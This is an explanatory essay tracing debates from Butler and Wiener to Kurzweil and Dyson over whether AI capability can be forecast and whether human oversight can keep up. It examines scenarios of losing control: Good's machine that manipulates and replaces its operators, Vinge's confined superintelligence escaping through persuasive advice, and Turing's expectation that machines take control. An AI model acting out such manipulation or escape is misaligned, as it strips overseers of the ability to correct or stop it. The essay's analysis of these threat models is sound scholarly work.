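# Whether AI progress can be forecast, and whether human oversight can keep pace with it

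## The two questions and how they arose, 1863 to 1993

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Human oversight of AI is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. The main question in forecasting is whether AI capability, meaning what a system can do when someone sets it a task, grows along a predictable path. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is known for answering yes, with a law of exponential progress. The main question about oversight is whether people can still oversee machines whose workings they do not understand. The historian of technology George Dyson (2019) doubts that they can in *The Third Law*, which builds on much older writers.

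The two questions are linked because a forecast can give people time to prepare oversight. Suppose a method for checking an AI system's work takes three years to develop. People who know five years ahead that they will need it can have it ready with two years to spare. With only six months' notice, they must either hold the system back or run it unchecked for two and a half years. Even with a good forecast, somebody still has to invent the method.

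### The basic concepts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, and about half of the rise comes in the last year. With a doubling time of d years, the size after t years is x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d), where x₀ is the starting size. On an ordinary chart, the curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. A bend in the line means that the rate of growth has changed.

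Real growth usually meets a limit. An S-curve starts out like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling, as the share of households that own a telephone did. In the standard version, the yearly growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where r is the initial rate, x the current level and K the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1%, too little to detect in noisy data. The main trouble with extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart is that numbers that fit an exponential also fit the bottom of an S-curve.

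Plotting AI progress requires a measure for the vertical axis. A common choice is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing systems. A model that solves 350 out of 500 mathematics problems scores 70%. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they level off near the top even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Another choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs nearly 10²² in a hundred days, and a thousand such chips perform nearly 10²⁵.

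Training a language model starts with pretraining. The model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the actual next word a probability p, the loss for that word is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 1.39 when p is a quarter. The pretraining loss is the average over many words. Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to good results, such as code that passes its tests.

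Nobody writes rules for the model to follow at either stage, which is how a trained network differs from a written program. If a programmer writes a mail filter with a line that blocks messages from unknown senders containing the word "lottery", anyone who wonders why a message vanished can find that line. A trained filter is a large collection of numbers that the training procedure arrived at by trial and correction. The engineers wrote the procedure and picked the data, but they can read every number and still not know why the message vanished. The contrast is almost as old as the field. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a survey for *Fortune* magazine, Burck (1964) compared ordinary programs with the Perceptron, a device by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt whose connections grew stronger after successful responses.

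Oversight consists of three abilities that can fail separately: seeing what an AI system did, judging it, and correcting it in time. If a system rewrites a bank's payment software overnight, the engineers need a complete record of the changes, the ability to tell sound changes from harmful ones, and a way to undo any harm before the morning's payments go out. They might have a complete record that nobody can follow, or recognize a harmful change only after the payments have gone out.

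### Butler and Turing on machines taking over

The fear that machines might end up in charge is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler applied Charles Darwin's new theory to machinery. He traced a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern. He also identified a vestigial organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which had once been a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table. Butler argued that machines evolved because people kept rebuilding and improving the useful ones. In his view, people were breeding their own successors, and machines were evolving faster than plants and animals ever had.

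Butler expected machines to gain supremacy through people's growing dependence on them, without outwitting anybody. The machines also depended on people to build, feed and repair them, so he expected them to treat people kindly, roughly as people treat horses and dogs. But more people every day were spending their lives tending machinery, and he thought the machines' supremacy was "simply a question of time". He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

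The letter is partly a joke, with a passage on courtship between steam engines, and it contains no rate or date that anyone could check. But it makes a serious argument about control. People might fully understand their machines and keep a working off switch, yet find the consequences of using it too harmful to accept.

Butler's machines could not reproduce without human help. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that this was a matter of complexity. Machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments.

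Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, was blunter. He thought that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and he went directly on to say that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in the lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, cites a milder warning from Turing, also from 1951: even if people kept the machines subservient, say by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species ought to feel greatly humbled. Turing had therefore considered the off switch, but neither remark explains why it should fail.

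### Wiener's argument from speed, and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) explained how people could lose effective control of a machine. Wiener was the mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He rejected the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and that its makers can therefore step in whenever they like. He allowed that people may, in principle, be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour sooner or later. But over a limited range of tasks, machines already worked far faster than people, without being any cleverer, so understanding might come long after the machine had finished, when criticism would have no effect. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts too slowly and hits the wall before the car can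 stop. To avoid disaster, he argued, human understanding had to develop in step with the machine's performance.

In modern terms, the argument is that oversight works only if people can notice what a machine is doing, work out that it is wrong, and act before the machine does something irreversible. Faster machines reduce the time available without reducing the time people need.

Machines that learn make matters worse because people also need longer to understand them. Wiener's example was checkers. The simplest game-playing programs gave fixed weights to such things as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chose the move with the best total. A learning program also reviewed past games and shifted the weights towards those associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. Wiener concluded that the designer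 no longer effectively understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

He also concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers, but the checkers example is not enough evidence for that. The programmer could not predict the machine's next move but could switch it off before it moved, and the game had no irreversible consequences.

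Wiener's argument about information was stronger. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but cannot stand, because the brain gets no signals about the position of the limbs. An operator who has a working switch but does not know when to use it has a similar problem. This can happen even when the machine is neither fast nor intelligent. Wiener wrote that the owner of a bottle factory run for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

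He therefore argued that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He imagined a learning machine in charge of a push-button war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars of that kind to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that counted as a win but destroyed the country.

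Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned to beat him, answered in the journal *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of his reply, in which he argues that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the odd malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. He attributes its apparent intentions to the programmer, who either specified them directly or set the rules by which they were derived.

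Four years later Samuel explained his position to Burck at more length. He expected programs that would modify their own rules, program other machines, and even design more powerful ones. But people would first have to show a machine how to do these things, which would require them to understand more themselves. On this view, human understanding and control would grow ahead of machine capability. His program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it complete in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

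With that last remark, Samuel concedes Wiener's premise, because a person who would need years to do the analysis can't check it during the game. His denial that machines have a will also doesn't answer Wiener, since a bottle factory can ruin its owner without having one. Samuel's stronger point is that people must understand a task before a machine can perform it, which is nearly true of programs written by people.

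Samuel saw one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that learned by adjusting its own connections, as the Perceptron did. He thought anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck cited others' estimate that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But at those prices, the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with about a hundred connections each come to roughly $10 billion. Today's AI systems are trained networks, the case that Samuel's argument did not cover, though they are not copies of the brain.

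Samuel held to his view, calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) and still finding the fears largely unjustified in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's (Samuel, 1981). He also pointed out a poor forecast by Wiener, who had denied in the early 1950s that machines were about to take over translation, the transcription of speech or the work of file clerks. Information processing then became the computer's main use. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a sceptical account of the episode, likewise holds that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is a reasonable verdict on his predictions of mass unemployment, but his 1960 argument is conditional and gives no date. It applies whenever a machine acts faster than people can follow.

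### Good's explosion and Vinge's horizon

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for rapid progress in machine intelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The process is now called recursive self-improvement.

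Whether machine intelligence explodes depends on how quickly each new design gets harder, which Good's definition does not specify. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each later generation doubles the speed again. If every design is equally hard, the gaps between generations are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and an unlimited number of generations fits into two years. If each design is twice as hard as the one before, the gaps stay at 12 months, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If each is three times as hard, the gaps lengthen to 18 and then 27 months, and progress slows.

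Good's article opens, in the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). This condition is close to circular, because people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would already have to be safe when they asked. By 1970 Good had doubts about relying on an off switch. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, he warned that a machine that could be switched off could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch the machine's "motivation".

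He also thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the year 2000. Other forecasts from the period had mixed results. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years and, as Burck reported, stood by the prediction in 1964. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Wiener declined to guess when computers would play master-level chess because he was not a chess expert, but friends of his expected it in 10 to 25 years. They were narrowly right, as a program earned a master's rating in 1983.

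Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the difficulty of prediction his main point. His list *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* gives a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the idea in print. In his 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", the point at which technological change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow and "our models must be discarded". Von Neumann had already used the word for a break in human history, and Julius Lukasiewicz had written in 1974 that a merely intelligent person could hardly predict the effects of an ultraintelligent device.

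Vinge still made a forecast in the paper. He inferred from the steady improvement of computer hardware that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, instead of leading to the runaway growth he expected, because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work.

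Vinge believed that people can roughly foresee when the change will come but not what will follow it. This is little help to anyone preparing to oversee such systems. They can't tell from a 25-year window which year to be ready for, and he expected the event itself to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, who might only have been "tweaking some parameters".

Vinge did not think that they could contain the result, either. He compared confinement to being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. One minute for them would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would sooner or later hit on "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Building rules into the machine was no better in Vinge's view, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions. His analogy adds an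 adversary to Wiener's mismatch of time scales, and its weak point is the assumption that the machine, like the prisoner, wants to get out. Samuel's objection that machines have no will of their own did not address Wiener's argument, but it is relevant to Vinge's, and to Good's machine that picks its own operators.

The early claims sort by subject as follows.

| | Speed | Understanding | Control |
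|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Machines develop faster than living things | No claim | Lost through dependence |
| Turing | Machines soon outstrip people | No claim | Machines take it at some stage |
| Wiener | Machines act faster than people react | Possible, but may come too late | Fails even with a working switch |
| Samuel, in Burck | Years of human analysis in seconds | Has to come before capability | Stays with people |
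| Good, in Vinge | Each machine designs a better one | No claim | Depends on a docile machine |
| Vinge | Runaway, faster than any earlier revolution | People cannot model what follows | Confinement and rules both fail |

The loss of control that Wiener describes follows from the other two entries in his row. Slowing the machine down until people could follow it would address his concern but not Butler's, because the people Butler describes understand their machines but have come to need them.

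## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999 to today

Vinge dated the arrival of superhuman intelligence from a general impression of how fast computer hardware was improving, whereas Ray Kurzweil used an equation. Kurzweil, whose inventions include the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind, took up forecasting to help him design products. In a talk, *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001), he explained that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for their product, so he collected data on how quickly technologies were improving and designed for the world in which a product would go on sale. He presented his "law of accelerating returns" in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and gave the mathematics in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001).

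### Tools that make better tools

The law starts from a feedback loop in which people use their best tools to make the next ones, so each improvement speeds up later improvements. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By the time of *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004), they used computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design. Spending creates a second loop. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it in total, and some of that money pays for further progress.

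The best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil treated it as one stage in a longer trend. He plotted 49 calculators and computers by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, and found that the rise had begun decades before the chip. It had continued through five successive technologies, which he calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001, so the line curves upwards even on a logarithmic chart.

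Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he claims that a new paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, so the chain of S-curves adds up to a continuing exponential. For example, engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

Computing power stays on Kurzweil's exponential trend only if each new paradigm arrives on time. If each paradigm improves price-performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, and a new one takes over every 20 years, the doubling time averages two years. If the next one takes 40 years, it averages four. Kurzweil had four past transitions as evidence, and he expected a fifth because firms invest heavily in alternatives when a technology nears its limit. He thought Moore's law would end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits,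 perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would follow. Chips in the 2020s are still made of silicon, but the graphics processors that run AI have the massive parallelism he expected of the next paradigm.

Kurzweil also applied the law to progress as a whole. He said its rate doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. That total counts each decade at the pace it reaches by its end; continuous growth gives closer to 15,000. A bigger problem is that progress, unlike computing speed per dollar, has no unit. Kurzweil measured it by the gaps between milestones such as the wheel and the World Wide Web, and someone who picked other milestones would get a different rate. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that debates about transformative AI are mostly philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological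 change, and that seems true of disagreement over Kurzweil's rate.

### The model and its algebra

Kurzweil's model relates V, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed, dW/dt = C₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = kW, where k = C₁C₂. Knowledge and speed therefore both grow exponentially, with W = W₀e^(kt) and a fixed doubling time.

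To make the doubling time shrink, he adds total spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially as N₀e^(at). More machines generate more knowledge, so dW/dt = C₂NV. Substituting as before gives dW/dt = kN₀e^(at)W. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now kN₀e^(at), which grows exponentially. Integrating gives the double exponential Kurzweil describes, with W proportional to exp(c·e^(at)), where c = kN₀/a.

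But the essay gives a different formula, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). The exponent grows only as the square of time, so the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each decade, rather than by a fixed factor as in a double exponential. The slip does not affect his dates, because he took them from a separate curve that is a double exponential.

A more serious weakness is that Kurzweil's model assumes a given amount of computing produces the same amount of new knowledge however much people already know. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2008), describes two competing forces in any economic era: innovators use up the easy ideas, while a growing economy lets people explore more ideas. Kurzweil's model includes only the second. Dividing the right-hand side by W^β adds the first, where β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. For any β above zero,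 W eventually grows in proportion to e^(at/β), an ordinary exponential. If spending grows by 10% a year and β is one half, knowledge grows by about 20% a year. That rate never increases, and if spending stops growing, knowledge no longer grows exponentially.

There is good evidence that β was above zero for chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. On this account, Moore's law held because the industry kept expanding its research effort. Kurzweil could reply that machines will eventually do the research. Finding out whether they have begun to requires measuring AI research itself.

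### The fitted curve and a processor of 2023

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

In 1900 the inner power equals 1, so the result is 10^(6 − 11), or 10⁻⁵, about one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the inner power equals 3.4, so the result is 10^(20.4 − 11), or 10^9.4. The doubling times below come from the slope of the curve.

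| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |

Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The curve reaches that level late in 2023. He pointed out that errors in the estimate hardly matter, because a brain a thousand times more complex would delay the date by only about nine years.

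The date depends much more on the shape of the curve. If growth had continued at its 2000 pace, $1,000 would have bought a brain's worth of computing in about 2028. A straight line through Kurzweil's values for 1900 and 2000 on the logarithmic chart gives 2048. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu argues that the curve bends upward because the points were chosen selectively, and a very old one pulls the early part down. He adds that chip engineers in 2001 already expected the unusually fast gains of the time to end. Kurzweil defends the curve by pointing to the length of the record. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he extended the chart to 2008 and called the growth "perfectly smooth".

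Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card on sale in 2023, can be used to test Kurzweil's forecast. Its list price was $1,599, or about $930 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 83 trillion standard 32-bit operations a second, or roughly 9 × 10¹³ per $1,000 in 2001 dollars. Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain is more than 200 times higher. This comparison is a little unfair to him, because he said that his figures for 2000 onward assumed simple neural-network calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The card's 8-bit arithmetic, which suits neural networks, runs at about 660 trillion operations a second. By that measure, the card falls short of his estimate by a factor of nearly 30.

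Kurzweil's curve reached these two levels in about 2016 and 2019, so the card was roughly four to seven years late. I would call that a good forecast of hardware over two decades, but it is poor support for the double exponential, because growth continued without accelerating. Measured from the curve's value for 2000, price-performance doubled every 1.3 to 1.5 years on average, slightly slower than the 1.2 years he had fitted for that year.

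*Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a hostile blog post, finds a much larger error in Kurzweil's prediction because it uses an iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion operations a second. A graphics card is the better comparison, since it is built for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need.

### From fast hardware to intelligence

Kurzweil called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he preferred to derive the software from the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in growing detail and then copy its methods. Eventually they would scan it from the inside with "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells, which he expected to be viable by 2030.

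In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that scientific understanding does not grow the way computer hardware improves. They argued that natural systems turn out to be more complicated the more closely scientists study them, so each advance calls for more specialised knowledge and new theory. They called this the complexity brake. Kurzweil replied that the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, limits how complicated the brain's design can be, so the brain must repeat simple patterns many times. But even aLimited amount of information can be very hard to understand, and a team of engineers would need years to work through 50 million bytes of unfamiliar program code, even with a manual.

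AI developers mostly went around the brake. The 2001 essay also mentions a second route, in which engineers train large neural networks to understand language. Kurzweil expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read "all of the world's literature". Developers train language models in much this way, though it happened somewhat later than he said. This shortcut lets developers build a capable system without understanding how it works, which helps Kurzweil's forecast but makes oversight harder.

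### Progress outside computing

In 2001 Kurzweil said the law applied to "all of technology". By 2010 he had limited it to information technologies and complained about critics who asked where the eight-bladed razors were. He now expected biology to speed up because genetics had become a form of information. *The Singularity Is Far*, an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, raises the concern that Kurzweil sees Moore's-law-type exponentials wherever he looks.

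Kurzweil has pushed back his life expectancy forecast by roughly 25 years in 25 years. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year every year within a decade, which would in effect let them outrun ageing. Luu checked the starting figure and found gains of about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, where much of the gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports him as saying that ageing could stop being a one-way street within about a decade.

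His economic forecast did no better. The 2001 essay predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would double about every decade. Starting from 3.5%, that implies growth of about 14% a year by the early 2020s. *Kurzweilomics revisited*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024, first in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and then in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that official statistics miss improvements in quality, but he estimated that this hides only about one percentage point of growth a year. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he acknowledged a "productivity puzzle".

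In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin offered an explanation. He took Moore's law seriously and asked how very cheap computing would affect the rest of the economy. The answer depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more, so computing takes up a growing share of the economy and pulls overall growth towards its own pace. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less, so computing becomes almost free and stops contributing to growth. Steady growth of around 3% requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

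In 2005 Quiggin thought the true figure was a little above one. In communications, where the value was high, technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990, at least for whatever could be digitised. But many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computation. Much of life had also hardly sped up. For example, Quiggin's copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive by post from America, as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day.

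Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), commenting that Kurzweil's book had previewed nearly all the current claims about AI and growth. He returned to the theme in November in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. The October subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. The elasticity argument does not depend on that comparison, because AI could become very capable and still leave economic growth roughly where it was if people want only so much of what it produces.

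### His record as a forecaster

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's two famous predictions, that by 2029 an AI will do "everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, which is his version of the singularity. His dates have been fairly consistent. In the 1980s he expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, and the Hungarian news site ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September that he was keeping to his dates, though it gave the multiplier as a million rather than a billion.

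Neither date has arrived, so people judge him on his older forecasts, especially those he made in 1999 about 2009. In his 2010 assessment, he counted 147 of these and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that admirers often quote. An earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, had 108 predictions, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94%. Both counts draw on the same book, so the score depends partly on how he divides its sentences into separate predictions.

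Outsiders rate Kurzweil's predictions much lower than he does. Volunteers graded his forecasts for 2009 for Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and found slightly under a third true, about a third false and the rest in between. A later group of 34 volunteers graded 105 statements he had made in 1999 about 2019, and rated about half plainly false and only about a quarter true or mostly true. Luu's score is 7%, but it covers a list of predictions on Wikipedia, so it does not directly contradict the 86%.

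Most of the disagreement is about wording. Kurzweil had written that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as correct because people wore iPods on their sleeves and blouses. He had also predicted telephones that translate speech. None were on sale in June 2009, but phone apps could do it by the end of the year. He argued that a miss by a few years should count as essentially correct, because his predictions were about decades, not particular years. That is a fair point, but AI for Good, a United Nations platform, quotes him as saying that 86% of them were correct "to the year".

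Easy predictions also raise a forecaster's score when accuracy is measured as a raw percentage. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, which was false, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which one volunteer had to mark as true. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because he made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones, and gives the physicist and futurist Michio Kaku 3%.

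One commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, and that several of his software forecasts for 2019, such as usable speech recognition and translation, came true only in the last few years before the deadline. I would generally trust him on the direction of computing but add some years to his dates. For medicine and the economy, I see little reason in his record to trust even the direction of the trend.

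### Losing control, and merging with the machines

Kurzweil agrees with Wiener that machines will become too fast for people to follow. He wrote in 2001 that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they have a hand "on the plug". He was referring to unenhanced people, his term for people as they are now. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep pace with machines, and Kurzweil proposes to achieve this by speeding up human thought. Billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries would link neurons to one another and to outside computers, and eventually most of a person's thinking would take place in the added hardware.

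Kurzweil also assures readers that machine intelligence should still count as human, because it derives entirely from human civilisation. For anyone who prefers to remain biological, he says, the machines will act as "transcendent servants", meeting every need with a trivial part of their capacity.

Even on Kurzweil's own schedule, people would have to oversee superior machines for up to 16 years with partial enhancements at best. He dates human-level AI to 2029 and says that such a machine will "necessarily soar past" the human level, but he places the great multiplication of human intelligence in 2045. The nanobots that were to provide the enhancements do not exist in 2026. He also gives no reason why machines that serve people would continue to do so. Their descent from human civilisation is not a reason, since human civilisation has also produced many dangerous things.

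Kurzweil has recently broadened his idea of merging with machines. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". Merging in this sense needs no implants, but it also no longer gives people the speed to follow what the machine does. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects to the stronger version of merging because, after enough changes to the brain, the person who remains may not be the one who agreed to them. If she is right, a merger could produce a competent overseer but end the life of the person it was supposed to keep in control.

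Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000, he called for relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous, particularly self-replicating ones. Kurzweil usually defended Joy against critics who thought such technologies were a century away, but he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that competition made it unrealistic to abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology, and that doing so would mean forgoing cures and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise.

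Kurzweil favoured narrow bans. Nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that can replicate in the natural environment. Replicating devices would have to fetch their instructions from a secure central server, so that cutting off the server would stop them. These controls are sensible for small machines that cannot plan, but they don't restrict machine intelligence, the technology he expected to surpass people.

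Kurzweil offered computer viruses as reassurance. They had spread without destroying the networks because engineers had developed defences in response, and he expected a deadlier threat to provoke a stronger response. But the engineers had time to build their defences after seeing the damage.

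## George Dyson's case that intelligent machines escape understanding, 1997 to today

George Dyson thinks people will build intelligent machines without learning how they work, and will lose control of them so gradually that nobody decides to give it up. Kurzweil, by contrast, expected researchers to copy the brain's methods, and people to keep up with the machines by enhancing themselves. Dyson, a son of the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a historian and kayak builder who dropped out of high school. He argues from historical cases and gives no rates or dates, so nobody can score his predictions the way volunteers scored Kurzweil's.

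### Collective intelligence and self-copying code

Dyson took the title of *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) from Butler's letter. According to the philosopher Peter Suber's *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, Dyson argues that all intelligence is collective. A brain is intelligent even though no single neuron is, and Dyson thought a larger intelligence was forming in the same way from people, computers and the links between them. Salon (1997) contrasted this with the older expectation that AI would be cleverly written code from a laboratory. On Dyson's account, it might emerge without anyone planning it. *Global Intelligence* (2008) quotes his introduction, in which he sides with nature but suspects that nature is "on the side of the machines".

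Suber found the thesis plausible but complained that Dyson left it impressionistic, confining it to short remarks at the ends of chapters that had little connection to the chapters' evidence. The criticism is fair. For example, a market sets prices that no trader worked out, but Dyson would need to explain what else a network must do to count as intelligent.

*Turing's Cathedral* (2012) is a history of the computer that von Neumann's group built in Princeton after the Second World War. The computer's memory held instructions in the same form as data, so a string of digits could represent a quantity or tell the machine to add two quantities. Edge's *George Dyson* calls this the transition from numbers that mean things to numbers that do things. Programs could now copy and alter other programs. In the 1950s Nils Barricelli used the Princeton machine to study populations of numbers that reproduced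 and combined. In an interview with Martin Eiermann for *The European*, Dyson said that code had since begun evolving "in the wild", and much faster than genes. But people still chose most of the software that spread, much as Butler's engineers chose which machines to improve.

### Programs and patterns of connection

By 2019 Dyson was writing mainly about control. In *Childhood's End*, Dyson (2019) recalls that programmers once controlled computers by writing their instructions, but that machines then began giving instructions to other machines, and it became hard to find anyone in control. He expects control to pass from digital to analog computing.

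Digital computing works in discrete steps on discrete symbols, while analog computing uses continuous quantities. In *The Third Law*, Dyson illustrates the difference with two ways to find the middle of a road. The digital way is to measure the width to the nearest centimetre and divide by two, and the analog way is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. He adds that a programmer can change what a digital computer does by editing its code, whereas the behaviour of an analog computer such as a brain depends on how its parts connect, and there is no code to edit.

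Dyson argues that large networks of digital machines now behave like analog computers, and he gives the example of a live traffic map. Drivers get the map free in exchange for reporting their speed and position. When cars slow down on a main road, the map shows the delay and some drivers turn off into side streets. The main road then speeds up, the side streets fill, and the map changes again. Nobody chooses the resulting traffic pattern, and nothing except the traffic itself models it completely.

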